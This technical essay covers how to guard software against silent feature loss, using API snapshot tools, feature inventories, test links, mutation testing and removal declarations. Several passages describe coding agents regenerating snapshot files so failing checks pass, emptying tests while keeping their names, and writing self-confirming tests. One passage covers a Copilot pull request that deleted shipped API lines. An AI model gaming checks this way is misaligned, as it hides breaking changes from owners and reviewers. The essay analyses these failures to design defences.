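Suppose the backup program is also a library, so other programs can call `create_backup` and a few other functions. A snapshot file would cover those functions in four steps.

1. A tool reads the code and finds every function, class and constant that outside programs can use.
2. The tool writes a line for each one, usually with its name, its inputs and the type of its result. A developer commits the file.
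3. At every later change, the tool reads the code again and compares the result with the stored file. If they differ, the check fails.
4. To pass the check, the developer has to change the file as well as the code. The altered line then appears in the diff, where a reviewer can see it.

The tool makes no judgement about whether the change is a good one.

### .NET: a mark for each removal

On .NET, Microsoft's software platform, the snapshot consists of two files. According to skills.sh's *dotnet api surface validation*, a set of instructions for coding agents, `PublicAPI.Shipped.txt` lists the interface of released versions and `PublicAPI.Unshipped.txt` lists what developers have added since the last release.

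Microsoft's check, implemented in *DeclarePublicApiAnalyzer.Impl.cs*, reports any public item in the program that has no line in either of the two files. It also reports any line whose item no longer exists, unless the unshipped file marks that item as removed. Finally, it reports any item that is marked as removed but still exists in the code.

If the backup library were written for .NET and a developer deleted its backup function, the two files would contain these lines:

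```text
PublicAPI.Shipped.txt
BackupTool.Archive.CreateBackup(string! folder) -> int

PublicAPI.Unshipped.txt
*REMOVED*BackupTool.Archive.CreateBackup(string! folder) -> int
```

The line gives the function's full name, its input (`string!` means text that must be present) and its result (`int` means a whole number). The original line stays in place, and the new one cancels it. This is close to a declared removal, but the line has no field for a reason.

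Changing a function also produces a removal mark. For example, *Update PublicAPI.Unshipped.txt*, a commit to Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET Core, marks the function `GetSupportedContentTypes` as removed. The next line of the file lists the same function again, except that callers no longer have to supply one of the text values it used to require. A reviewer who sees a removal mark therefore has to look for a matching new line before concluding that the function is gone.

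At each release, a script moves the new lines into the shipped files and empties the unshipped ones. It also deletes the removal marks, so anyone who wants to know when a function was removed has to search the project's history. The inventory entry for `--dry-run` described earlier would keep that information in the file.

### Go: a list that only grows

The programming language Go has a stricter system. Its `api` directory contains one file for each released version, with one feature per line. Once a version is released, its file is frozen. Later files only add features, so together the files list every feature promised so far.

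A separate file, `except.txt`, lists the features that may disappear without breaking what Go's developers consider true compatibility. In an early version of Go's instructions, these exceptions all came from one package.

Go also puts planned features into files named after the numbers of the proposals its developers accepted. Since version 1.19, every line has also had to end with its proposal's number. A reader who wonders whether a feature is deliberate can use the number to look up the discussion.

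This strictness makes sense for a language because many programs depend on it. The owner of a small backup program would probably find it excessive, since a mistaken feature would stay on the list permanently.

### Kotlin: a file that one command rewrites

JetBrains' *binary-compatibility-validator*, a tool for Kotlin libraries, has two commands. `apiDump` writes the library's public interface to a file, replacing any earlier version, and `apiCheck` compares the code with that file. JetBrains recommends that developers read through the first file before committing it. After that, any change to the interface, even a harmless addition, makes `apiCheck` fail. The developer then runs `apiDump` and confirms that only the expected lines have changed.

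JetBrains now only maintains this tool and adds new features to a successor within Kotlin's standard build software. The equivalent commands there are `updateKotlinAbi` and `checkKotlinAbi`. Kotlin's current documentation (April 2026) warns developers to update the stored file only when they are confident that the new version is compatible with the old.

Neither version of the tool marks removals. When a function disappears, its line disappears too, and the file looks the same whether or not the developer meant to delete the function.

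| System | The deleted function's line | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| .NET | Stays in the shipped file until the next release | The same line with `*REMOVED*` in front |
| Go | Stays for good | A line in the list of exceptions |
| Kotlin | Disappears when the developer runs `apiDump` | Nothing |

Android developers have similar tools. AndroidX's *Binary Compatibility Validator*, for example, reads files in the JetBrains format and checks specifically for incompatible differences, so it need not flag a harmless addition.

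### What happens when an agent regenerates the file

Snapshot files rely on a developer stopping to think when the check fails, but an agent may simply make the check pass. Suppose it deletes `create_backup` while tidying a Kotlin version of the library. `apiCheck` fails, the agent runs `apiDump`, and the check passes. The new file accurately describes the edited program but no longer lists the function, which other people's programs call, so only someone who reads the file's diff can notice the loss.

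Banning `apiDump` wouldn't work, because an agent needs the command whenever it adds a function. The same run that records a new function also deletes the line for any function that has been lost, so a reviewer learns very little from seeing the command in a log of the agent's actions.

Some teams have automated this step for people as well. Stream's *Keeping public API in check with the Kotlin binary validator plugin* describes a script that runs `apiCheck` whenever a developer tries to commit, and runs `apiDump` if the check fails. Stream's merge check then confirms that the file is up to date. The script saves developers some tedious work, but once the regenerated file is in the pull request, the merge check will pass even if the deletion of an API was accidental.

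The .NET system has a similar gap despite its removal marks. Its check compares the edited code with the edited files and has no access to the files on the base branch. If an agent deletes both a function and its line in the shipped file, the check finds no mismatch.

GitHub's Copilot agent made an edit of this kind in July 2025, in the pull request *[Blazor] Remove obsolete APIs from Components* (2025). It was asked to remove parts of a Microsoft web framework that were already marked as obsolete, and it deleted their lines from the shipped files. A reviewer told it to leave those files alone and add `*REMOVED*` lines to the unshipped ones, which it did. Nobody lost a feature by surprise, because the removals were intended and the agent described them openly. But a person had to catch the mistake in the record, and the agent could have made the same edit while removing a function that somebody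 still needed.

These diffs can be hard to read. Barré, in *Generate and review the public API of a .NET library*, complains that the .NET files don't use normal C# syntax, and that a library may have several of them if its interface varies between versions of the platform. Barré's alternative generates the list from the compiled program. Routine maintenance can also hide an accidental deletion among legitimate changes. In November 2025, Copilot ran the release script for ASP.NET Core, and the resulting pull request, *Run mark-shipped.cmd script on release/10.0 branch*, changed 165 files, adding 1,554 lines and deleting 1,715. Almost no reviewer would notice one wrongly deleted line in a diff of that size.

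A script could catch removals by comparing the new file with the copy on the base branch and listing every removed line. Reviewers should also look at changes to the tool's settings. In the JetBrains tool, one setting turns off the check, and others exclude chosen classes or whole packages from the list.

### What the tools can't see

A snapshot tool records a function's name, the inputs it accepts and the type of result it returns. It misses much of what users depend on, as some possible changes to the backup program show.

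| Change to the program | Does the snapshot change? |
|---|---|
| `create_backup` disappears | Yes |
| `create_backup` also requires a destination | Yes |
| `create_backup` returns the number of files found instead of the number copied | No, because both are whole numbers |
| The table of options loses its row for `--dry-run` | No, because the row is data inside the program |
| The program reads `keep` from a settings file, where the value is now 3 instead of 10 | No, because the program reads the value only when it runs |
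| The program returns exit code 0 instead of 2 when it skips files | No, because no function's name, inputs or result type changes |

None of the six entries in the program's original inventory is an interface function, so a snapshot like those used for .NET, Go or Kotlin would contain none of them. The careless tidy-up would pass the check without anyone having to regenerate the snapshot. These systems suit libraries much better than command-line programs.

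The owner could get closer by taking a snapshot of the program's help text, which lists its commands and flags. If the program builds that text from the table of options, removing `--dry-run` changes the snapshot. But hand-written help text may still list a flag that no longer works, and exit codes often don't appear in help text at all.

Microsoft's *Breaking changes*, a guide for library developers, distinguishes binary breaking changes, which alter the public interface that compiled programs rely on, from breaking changes in behaviour. Snapshot files deal with the interface, but they can have gaps even there. Stream notes that the Kotlin tool leaves out "reified" functions because they exist in the source code but not in the compiled interface. Stream considers this a minor problem, since changes to these functions are rare and usually obvious in the source.

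The instructions on SkillsMP are for a broader scan, in which an agent searches for stored data, background jobs, test names, screens, documentation and the web addresses that the program responds to. This would pick up many features that are not interface functions. But the agent finds most of them by looking for typical patterns of code, so it can miss a feature built in an unusual way. Under the instructions, the agent should treat fewer than ten rows for a sizeable program as a sign that it missed something.

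The same instructions list what the scan can't determine, such as who may perform which action, how discounts combine, and what changes when someone turns a feature flag on. An agent may well be able to describe what the code for these rules does, but it can't tell from the code whether the rules are what the owner wanted. If an earlier edit changed `keep` from 10 to 3 by mistake, a fresh scan will record 3 as the correct value.

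### Generated and hand-written lists

Generated lists are accurate about names because the tool takes them directly from the code. They also take little effort to keep up to date, which matters given how soon functions in agent-written code were removed in Pham and Ghaleb's study. But they give every item equal weight. A function that hundreds of programs call gets one line, the same as a helper function that someone made public by accident.

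A hand-written list can separate the two, and it can describe behaviour that no function name reveals. It can also be wrong when it is written or become wrong after a later edit. SkillsMP says documentation is the only one of its six sources that records the author's intent, but that it is often out of date. It tells users to expect a mismatch of roughly 10–20% between the scan and the previous owner's idea of the program, because owners forget some features and remember others that don't exist. The figure is a rule of thumb with no data behind it, but it is plausible that owners misremember in these ways.

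A project can have both by generating the names and writing the promises by hand. For the backup program, a script could extract every command and flag from the table of options and compare them with the inventory:

- If the code has a flag without an entry, the check fails until somebody either writes an entry or records that the flag carries no promise. This would catch `--verbose` and `--encrypt`, the unlisted flags from the earlier examples.
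- If the inventory has an active entry whose flag is missing from the code, the check fails. This would catch the loss of `--dry-run`.

The script in this design may add a draft entry for a new flag, but it must never delete or reword an existing one. This rule is based on Go's frozen files. It removes the main danger of `apiDump`, because the command an agent runs routinely can no longer erase a promised feature from the inventory. The agent would have to edit the entry directly, which is easier to recognise as deliberate.

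The comparison shows only that a flag exists. `--dry-run` could be in the table of options and still copy every file, so the behaviour described in each entry needs its own test. Someone also has to write that description. If the agent that added the flag writes it, the entry may describe what the code happens to do, so the owner has to check it against what they asked for.

The existing systems partly combine the two kinds of list. In .NET, people or agents write the removal marks and the tool checks them against the code. Go attaches a recorded decision to each line. The JetBrains tool lets developers label a function as internal in the code, which keeps it out of the snapshot even if it has to be public for technical reasons.

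SFI, a Python library for analysing the motion of particles, similarly combines generated and hand-maintained inventories for coding agents. SFI's *Playbook* tells an agent to search a generated map of the interface before it writes anything, in case the feature already exists. After adding a public function, the agent must regenerate the map with a script and update a hand-maintained table of recommended imports. The merge check runs the same script in a checking mode and rejects any pull request whose map is out of date.

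That check keeps the map accurate but doesn't protect the functions in it, because a map regenerated after a deletion is also up to date. SFI covers removals with written instructions instead. An agent must stop and ask the user before it removes a public function or changes how other code calls it. If it renames one, it must keep the old name working for at least one release. Like Anthropic's instructions about its feature list, these rules work only if the agent follows them.

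## Linking entries to tests

Because each entry's behaviour needs its own test, the owner has to know which test checks which entry. A project can record this in both directions, so that each entry names its tests and each test names its entry:

```text
Inventory:   "id": "BK-04",  "tests": ["test_dry_run"]

Test file:   @entry("BK-04")
             def test_dry_run(): ...
```

Linking entries to tests is modeled on requirements traceability, a practice in safety-critical software. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) lists standards for cars, medical devices and aircraft under which developers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that verifies it.

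Teams usually keep these links in spreadsheets or separate tools, so nothing warns a developer who deletes a linked test. Schlathölter addresses this by generating a named piece of code for each requirement and having the tests refer to it. When someone withdraws the requirement, developers first see warnings, and after a grace period the program no longer builds. A small project can get much of this protection from a script that rejects unknown identifiers. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) describes a plug-in that checks test labels this way.

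### Finding missing and deleted tests

Links can reveal four faults:

- An entry has no test.
- A test serves no entry.
- An entry's test has been deleted.
- An entry's test still passes but no longer checks what the entry says.

A script can find all but the last by comparing lists:

1. Read the active entries, and the tests they name, from the inventory on the base branch.
2. Run the edited program's tests and list the ones that ran.
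3. Report every entry that names no test.
4. Report every test that an entry names but that did not run.
5. Report every test that ran but that no entry names, unless its label says "internal".

The script lists the tests that ran because an agent can leave a test in its file but mark it to be skipped. It reads the base branch's inventory to avoid the gap in the .NET check, since an agent could delete a test and also remove its name from the entry. The entry has to name the test because deleting a test also deletes its label, so with labels alone `BK-04` would look as if it had never had a test.

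Suppose that five of the backup program's forty tests belong to entries, one covers the unlisted `--verbose` flag, and 34 check internal functions and carry the label "internal". Nobody has written a test for exit code 2. After the careless tidy-up, the script finds the following:

| Entry | Test it names | Did the test run? |
|---|---|---|
| `BK-01`: `run` | `test_run` | Yes |
| `BK-02`: `restore` | `test_restore` | Yes |
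| `BK-03`: `list` | `test_list` | Yes |
| `BK-04`: `--dry-run` | `test_dry_run` | **No** |
| `BK-05`: `--exclude` | `test_exclude` | Yes |
| `BK-06`: exit code 2 | **None** | |

It also reports that `test_verbose` serves no entry.

The deleted test should block the merge. Renaming the test would have produced the same report, and the agent would have to propose the new name for the entry. The missing test for exit code 2 is an older problem, so it need not block this pull request, but the owner now knows that the entry is untested. `test_verbose` suggests that the inventory lacks a feature someone once thought worth testing.

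A report of entries without tests would also have exposed the missing test in Meiklejohn's app, if there had been an entry for submitting a post. *Feature Manifest Management*, a set of instructions for coding agents, includes a similar report, which lists source files that belong to no feature and finished features that have no tests.

### Breaking a feature on purpose

A link shows that a test exists, but the test may not check what the entry describes. An agent could empty `test_dry_run` but keep its name, and the test would pass every time. A test can also become outdated, for example if the owner extends the entry but nobody extends the test.

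Mutation testing can expose both problems. Someone deliberately plants a fault in a copy of the program and runs the test. If the test fails, it has caught the fault. If it passes, it can't tell the working feature from the broken one. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the mutation score is the share of faults caught:

**mutation score = faults caught ÷ faults planted**

According to its entry, `--dry-run` prints the paths, one per line, and copies nothing. The existing test uses a folder of three files and fails if the program stops with an error or copies anything. The table shows how this test does on six planted faults, and how a fuller test would do if it also checked the output against the three expected paths.

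| Planted fault | Existing test | Fuller test |
|---|---|---|
| The program rejects `--dry-run` as an unknown option | Caught | Caught |
| The program ignores the flag and copies all three files | Caught | Caught |
| The program copies only the first file | Caught | Caught |
| The program prints nothing | Missed | Caught |
| The program leaves the last file out of the list | Missed | Caught |
| The program prints all the paths on one line | Missed | Caught |

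The existing test checks only half of the entry, so it scores 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, while the fuller test scores 100%. An agent could break the printed list completely and the existing test would still pass.

Some planted changes, such as swapping two steps whose order doesn't matter, don't affect behaviour. No test should fail because of them, so the formal definition in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) leaves them out of the total. The score also depends on which faults someone thought to plant. If `--dry-run` ignored subfolders, the fuller test would miss the fault because its folder has no subfolders.

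It takes less work to plant one large fault by replacing the whole feature with code that does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this to judge tests that agents had written. In one task, the code under test applied a rule to incoming emails, and the do-nothing version returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested emails the program had already seen. It checked that the result was 0, that no calls had been made and that two messages remained. All three were also true of the do-nothing version, so the fault went undetected. The reference tests checked visible effects, such as deleted messages, and correctly failed on the do-nothing version.

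A test for `--dry-run` can easily have the same weakness, because half of the entry is a requirement that something *not* happen, and a program that does nothing meets that requirement.

Developers more often measure coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage can be misleading, because running a line doesn't check its result, and because it doesn't account for missing code. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, describe a function that should average the whole numbers between two limits, but return -1 if the first limit is larger. If an agent forgets the special case, two ordinary tests still reach 100% coverage. The test that would expose the mistake adds no coverage, so it looks redundant. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites earlier research in which coverage was not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness after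 controlling for the suite's size, but catching planted faults was correlated with catching real ones.

Tools can plant simple faults by rule, for example by changing "less than" to "greater than" or removing a call to another function. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) notes that this keeps the faults independent of the model that wrote the code. An agent can also invent faults, and *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis in which language models' faults resembled real bugs more closely than rule-based ones did. For an inventory, it makes sense to start from the entry and plant at least one fault for each behavior it specifies.

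### Tests by the agent that wrote the feature

Suppose the owner wants `keep` to retain ten old backups in addition to the newest one, but an agent counts the newest as one of the ten. The agent writes code that retains nine old backups and a test that checks for nine. The test passes because it contains the same misunderstanding as the code. If another agent later corrects the code, the test fails and the correction looks like a regression.

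Cuadron and Gupta found that agents treat a request as done once their own tests pass, although those tests barely lower the chance of missing a mistake. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* recommends planting faults in the code to check the tests, especially when one agent writes both.

Writing a good test from a requirement is difficult even for an agent that hasn't written the feature. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,051 written requirements from eight real projects, with the code for each behaviour hidden. They ran the agents' tests on the working program and on versions with planted faults. For the setup whose tests passed most often, 82.8% of the tests passed on the working program, but only 33.8% also caught every fault that the developers' own test caught.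 No setup exceeded 35.9% on this second measure.

That standard is strict, since the developers' tests caught an average of about 121 faults each. The passing tests from the same setup caught 91% of those faults on average. Even so, when Qi and colleagues required tests to catch only 95% of those faults, the setup succeeded on 53.9% of the requirements.

Between 90% and 99% of the passing tests that missed faults did so where the requirement was unclear about the starting situation or didn't state the expected result. This is good evidence for stating both in each inventory entry. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found a similar gap in tests written from specifications. For most models, 88% to 96% of the tests were valid, but they caught only 38% to 56% of planted faults.

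People write weak tests too. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) examined more than 200,000 files and found about the same split between strong and weak checks in agents' tests as in people's. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' tests have far higher coverage than people's. Much of that advantage comes from writing more tests, and quality drops sharply in larger projects.

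The main problem with an agent's test for its own feature is that the test is not independent. The owner can reduce this problem by approving the expected results before the agent writes any code, or by having a different agent write the test from the entry alone. Planting faults in the code helps with weak tests, but it doesn't reveal a misunderstanding shared by the code and the test. The agent's test for `keep` would catch a change from nine backups to eight, but it would still enforce nine, which is the wrong number.

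### Testing the program the way people use it

A unit test checks one small part of a program by itself, while an end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. Suppose an internal function called `preview_backup` prints the list of files for `--dry-run`. After the careless tidy-up, the function still works, so a unit test that calls it directly passes. But users can't reach the function, because the table of options has no row for the flag. An end-to-end test runs the actual command and gets an error.

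Agents produce code that nothing can reach. Cuadron and Gupta list this, together with faulty logic, among the four main causes of the failures they studied. Every entry therefore needs at least one end-to-end test, although unit tests still help locate the part that has broken.

End-to-end tests are slower, and more things outside the program can disturb them. People soon ignore a test that fails at random. *Beyond Test Presence* found that agents' tests were more likely than people's to give different results from one run to the next, particularly because they handled files incorrectly. Tests of a backup program handle files constantly, so each should create its own temporary folder.

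### Running the old tests on the new program

A merge check that runs the pull request's copy of the tests relies on files that the agent may have changed or deleted. It is safer to take the tests for existing entries from the base branch and run them on the edited program. The old `test_dry_run` would then fail after the tidy-up, even though the agent had deleted it.

Raghavendra and colleagues used a similar method to grade refactoring. They ran each project's tests before and after the agent's edit, looked for tests that had gone from passing to failing, and checked that the agent had not modified any test files.

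Old unit tests can fail for harmless reasons, such as a renamed internal function. End-to-end tests rarely have this problem because they depend only on what users can see, so they are the best tests to run from the base branch. If the owner has agreed to change or remove an entry, its old test no longer applies.

The inventory also helps determine whether a failing old test is obsolete or has exposed a regression. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent has to make this distinction. With an inventory, the test remains valid as long as its entry is active and unchanged. The agent can propose a change to the entry, but can't declare the test obsolete on its own.

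New tests should run on both the base branch and the edited program. A test for a new `--encrypt` flag should fail on the base branch, where the flag doesn't exist, and pass on the edited program. If it passes on both, it isn't testing the flag. Cuadron and Gupta applied this rule when they selected developers' tests for their experiment. The check works like mutation testing without the need to generate mutants, because the old program already lacks the new feature.

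### Kubernetes' conformance list

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many computers. Companies offer their own versions, and users need the same features to work in all of them. Kubernetes' *conformance tests* define the features that every version must support. Each test has a readable name, the release in which it became a conformance test, and a description of the required behaviour. One test requires that a program's output "MUST be sent to the pod's logs" by default (a pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs). A script collects the descriptions into a document, so people can see what is required without reading the code.

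Contributors first write an ordinary end-to-end test. It can join the list only after running reliably for at least two weeks, and the pull request that promotes it may not include unrelated changes to the test code. Designated reviewers must approve every promotion, removal or change.

Kubernetes stores the names of all its conformance tests in a file, and a check fails if someone adds or removes a test without updating that file. A script can regenerate the file, as with the Kotlin snapshots, but here a group responsible for the system's architecture has to review the result. An agent could therefore make the check pass but couldn't approve its own change.

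According to CNCF (2022), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, companies that want certification must run the tests on their own version and submit the logs as evidence, and a bot helps check the submissions.

This list consists of tests, so it leaves out any behaviour that has no test. According to the project's instructions, the tests do not adequately cover the behaviour it wants to require. Kubernetes also has a design for a separate list of behaviours, which would have its own reviewers and could include behaviours that nobody has tested yet. The separate list does not seem to have replaced the tests, because the instructions for contributors still define conformance by them. For the backup program, an untested entry such as exit code 2 is better than no entry, because the owner can see what is missing.

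### How accurately agents link requirements and tests

Researchers have mostly studied whether AI can reconstruct missing links. They measure recall, the share of true links that the AI finds, and precision, the share of its proposed links that are true.

*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, now a very old model, to match written use cases with written test cases from a healthcare system. The model found 93% of the correct links (recall), but only 58% of the links it proposed were correct (precision). Alturayeif and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the links.

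Results were worse for links between requirements and code. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on three projects. A single model that read all the code at once found 80.9% of the links, with a precision of 17.8%. When two agents argued for and against each link and a third decided, they found 71.0%, with a precision of 24.5%. An owner would still have had to reject about three of every four proposals. This task is harder than matching tests because one requirement may involve several files that share none of its vocabulary.

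Tambon and colleagues link tests to requirements by steering a model's attention towards one requirement and measuring whether this makes the model more confident that a given test matches. When they used this method to decide which tests to write next, the tests exposed 49% and 57% of the faults in two sets of small programming tasks, compared with 18% and 24% when they used code coverage instead. These figures show that the links are useful, but they don't measure how many links were correct.

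It seems easier for an agent to record links as it works. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), agents linked requirements to the parts of a system model as they generated it. The links to the system's behaviour matched an expert's exactly with all three language models tested, but with two of them, a third of the requirements had no such link. Raghavendra and colleagues asked agents to list every test they had added, and most models did this well. However, the survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) found that the fully generative systems it covered kept no record of which test belonged to which requirement, so an owner who wants these labels has to ask for them.

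None of these studies followed links between entries and tests through a long series of edits, so it is unknown how well agents keep those links up to date.

An agent could still save work by proposing links for an older program that has none, because a script can check each proposal. If the agent proposes that `test_exclude` belongs to `--exclude`, the script can break that flag in a copy of the program and run the test. If the test still passes, either the link is wrong or the test is too weak to protect the entry.

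## Declaring removals and breaking changes

The central rule of a feature inventory is that a listed feature counts as removed only if a declaration names its entry. If the feature stops working without such a declaration, it is broken, and the agent has to repair it or propose a declaration.

Deleting a feature's inventory entry along with the feature also leaves the removal undeclared, because the new file has no trace of either. A general remark in the pull request, such as "removed deprecated commands", doesn't count as a declaration, because the owner can't tell from it which entries are gone.

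### What a declaration contains

A full declaration names the entry and gives the reason for the removal, who approved it, the people or programs affected, and what they should do instead. The sample entry for `--dry-run` had fields for only some of this, so the version below adds three at the end. It omits the steps of the check.

```json
{
  "id": "BK-04",
  "kind": "flag",
  "behaviour": "run --dry-run prints the path of every file that a backup would copy, one per line, and copies nothing",
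  "status": "removed",
  "removed_on": "2026-12-14",
  "removal_reason": "list now shows the files waiting for backup, so the program has two previews to maintain",
  "affected": "People who type run --dry-run, and scripts that read its output, including tools/nightly.sh",
  "use_instead": "Run list. It prints the existing backups first, so a script must skip that part of the output",
  "removal_approved_by": "owner"
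}
```

The owner should be able to check the reason and disagree with it. "`list` now shows the files waiting for backup" meets that standard, but "simplifies the option parser" describes only the agent's convenience.

An agent can fill in part of the `affected` field by searching the project for uses of the flag. It can't search the scripts on users' own computers, so an empty search result doesn't justify writing "nobody".

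Writing down the replacement often shows that it is not quite equivalent. Here, a script that expects only paths will also receive a list of old backups. An owner who learns this may decide to keep the flag. If there is no replacement, the declaration should state that.

The agent leaves the last field empty, because an approval that the agent typed proves nothing.

The declaration belongs in the same pull request as the code that removes the feature. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes this rule for contracts between the parts of a program, with each contract change going into the same change request as the interface change. If the code were merged first, the base branch would contain an undeclared removal until someone wrote the declaration, and if the declaration were merged first, the inventory would list a working flag as removed.

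### Marking a breaking change in a commit message

Many projects already mark breaking changes in the short message that accompanies each commit. Conventional Commits, a widely known format for these messages, starts each one with a type, such as `feat` for a new feature, `fix` for a bug fix or `refactor` for reorganised code. The author marks a breaking change with an exclamation mark before the colon, with a footer that begins `BREAKING CHANGE:`, or with both:

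```text
refactor(cli)!: remove --dry-run

list now shows the files waiting for backup.

BREAKING CHANGE: run --dry-run now stops with an error. Use list instead.
```

Either mark is enough on its own. If the author uses only the exclamation mark, the first line has to describe the breaking change. The stricter *Commit message guidelines* from one project, secluded.site, always require the exclamation mark because it makes breaking changes easier to see in a list of commits.

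Breaking-change marks work with every type of commit, including `refactor` commits that tidy code. Release tools can work out the next version number from commit messages, and a `refactor` commit doesn't affect that number unless it carries a mark. If the careless agent had written "refactor: simplify option parsing", the tools would have left the version number unchanged even though users had lost `--dry-run`.

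This format has two weaknesses as a declaration. It marks the whole commit rather than each affected feature, so an agent that removes three flags in one commit needs only one exclamation mark. The tools also read only the commit message, so the mark is no more reliable than the agent's description of its own change.

The mark can also get lost during a merge. Some projects combine all the commits of a pull request into one, and the mark is lost if the maintainer who writes the new commit message doesn't repeat it.

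### Version numbers

Semantic Versioning is a set of rules for numbering releases so that users can tell whether an update is safe to install. A version has three numbers, as in 2.4.1. The last goes up for compatible bug fixes, the middle for compatible new features and the first for any incompatible change to the public interface. If the backup program is at 2.4.1, removing `--dry-run` makes the next release 3.0.0.

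Applying the rule requires knowing what the public interface is, so projects that use Semantic Versioning must declare theirs in the code or in documentation. A feature inventory could serve as that declaration. Without a declaration, an agent has no agreed basis for deciding whether a change is incompatible.

Version 1.16.0 of OpenSpec, the specification system for people and agents, dropped support for an old version of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript programs. According to Releasebot's *Fission AI Release Notes* (2026), this applies to people who install OpenSpec through the package manager npm. The notes list the change under "Breaking", but only the middle version number went up. Conventional Commits uses dropping an old Node version as an example of a breaking change, which would call for a new first number. Under Semantic Versioning, it is a breaking change only if the project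 counts the required Node version as part of its interface. An entry such as "runs on Node 20" would have settled this in advance.

Semantic Versioning exempts versions that begin with 0, because it treats them as early development in which anything may change at any time. Conventional Commits advises against exempting that phase, because somebody is probably using the software already, if only colleagues. That advice suits an inventory better, because an owner who lists a feature wants to hear about its removal, whatever the version number.

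Another rule covers removals noticed only after release. If version 2.4.2 went out without `--dry-run` by mistake, the owner should restore the flag in 2.5.0 and tell users about the faulty version where appropriate. The owner must not alter 2.4.2, since people may already have installed it.

A version number is too short to declare what a release removes or breaks. Users can tell from the change from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0 that something will break, but they have to look elsewhere to find out what.

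### OpenSpec's four headings

OpenSpec was designed for work with coding agents, and its format comes closer to a full declaration. The main specification describes the program's current behaviour as a series of named requirements, each with scenarios, which are concrete examples that someone could test. A proposed change has its own folder, with a file that groups the affected requirements under headings. When the work is finished, a command called `archive` merges the file into the main specification:

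| Heading | What `archive` does |
|---|---|
| ADDED | Appends the new requirement |
| MODIFIED | Replaces the old requirement with the new text |
| REMOVED | Deletes the requirement |
| RENAMED | Changes the requirement's name and keeps its text |

In one version of its instructions to agents, OpenSpec requires a reason and a migration path, meaning what users should do instead, for every removal. The removal of `--dry-run` would look like this:

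```markdown
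## REMOVED Requirements

### Requirement: Preview a backup
**Reason**: list now shows the files waiting for backup
**Migration**: Run list instead of run --dry-run
```

The same instructions tell agents to mark breaking changes in the proposal and to list the code and systems affected. OpenSpec's general guide is less strict. Its example removes a "Remember Me" feature with a short bracketed note that mentions the replacement and tells users to log in each time.

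After archiving, the main specification no longer mentions the removed requirement. The reason for the removal stays in the change's folder, which `archive` moves to a separate directory and labels with the date. This keeps the main specification short, but an agent that reads only that file can't tell that `--dry-run` ever existed. A variant, skills.cat's *openspec archiving*, lets the agent replace the requirement with a comment giving the date and reason. This serves the same purpose as keeping a removed entry in the inventory.

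An archived removal also doesn't prove that anyone updated the main specification. According to *CLI*, OpenSpec's command reference, `archive` normally prompts the user before it changes the specification. If the user declines, it still archives the change but leaves the specification as it was. An agent can skip the prompt with the option `-y`, which answers yes to every confirmation.

Before version 1.16.1, if an agent put a requirement under a heading other than the four OpenSpec recognizes, such as "DEPRECATED", the check passed with a warning and OpenSpec dropped the requirement. Since that version, released on 7 November 2026, the check fails instead, according to Releasebot. Any project that writes its own script for reading declarations should also make the check fail when the script can't read one, because the declaration would otherwise have no more effect than a missing one.

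### The order of operations, and removals of nothing

A variant called litespec uses the same four headings but applies them in a fixed order, set out in litespec's *Delta Specs*:

1. It renames requirements, so that later steps can use the new names.
2. It deletes the removed requirements, so that nobody's edits go into text that is about to disappear.
3. It replaces the modified requirements.
4. It appends the new ones.

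If one change both renames and rewrites a requirement, the order decides whether the rewrite finds its target.

litespec also rejects any attempt to remove or modify a requirement that doesn't exist. For an inventory, this catches slips that would otherwise look like proper declarations. If an agent drops `--dry-run` but writes `BK-40` instead of `BK-04`, the pull request appears to contain a declared removal, while the real entry has none.

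OpenSpec is more lenient at this stage. Its `validate` command reports a modification with a missing target only as information, and only `archive` blocks the merge. OpenSpec's stated reason, that another unfinished change may be about to add the missing requirement, is sensible. An inventory can use litespec's stricter rule because an agent doesn't need to remove a feature that the base branch doesn't have yet.

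litespec's removals consist of a name and nothing else, so they are easy to check but explain nothing. None of the three formats for declaring a removal has a required place for everything in the example for `--dry-run`:

| Format | Reason | Who is affected | What to do instead | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Commits | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional footer |
| OpenSpec's instructions to agents | Required | Affected code and systems, in the proposal | Required | No field |
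| litespec | No field | No field | No field | No field |

### A modification that hides a removal

litespec's own worked example shows how a feature can disappear under the wrong heading. The original requirement, for logging in with a username and password, has two scenarios. With valid credentials, the request succeeds, and with invalid ones, the program responds with an "unauthorized" error. The change modifies this requirement to switch the login method off by default in production. The new text has a scenario for valid credentials and one for production, but none for invalid credentials. Because a modification replaces the whole requirement, the old scenario is gone from the merged specification.

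The documentation warns authors about this and tells them to include every scenario they want to keep. OpenSpec's instructions give a similar warning and tell agents to copy the entire requirement before editing it. Both rely on the agent to be careful.

A script can do better by comparing the parts of each entry. If an agent edits the entry for `--dry-run` and removes the step "Confirm that the destination is still empty", the script should report a removal inside BK-04 and require a reason. OpenSpec has a display option that similarly helps human reviewers by comparing a modified requirement with the current one line by line.

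### Changes that are hard to classify

If an agent renames `--dry-run` to `--preview`, the entry's unchanged identifier shows that one entry was edited, but every existing command that uses `--dry-run` fails. A rename is therefore a breaking change unless the old name keeps working, and the declaration must include the new name for users.

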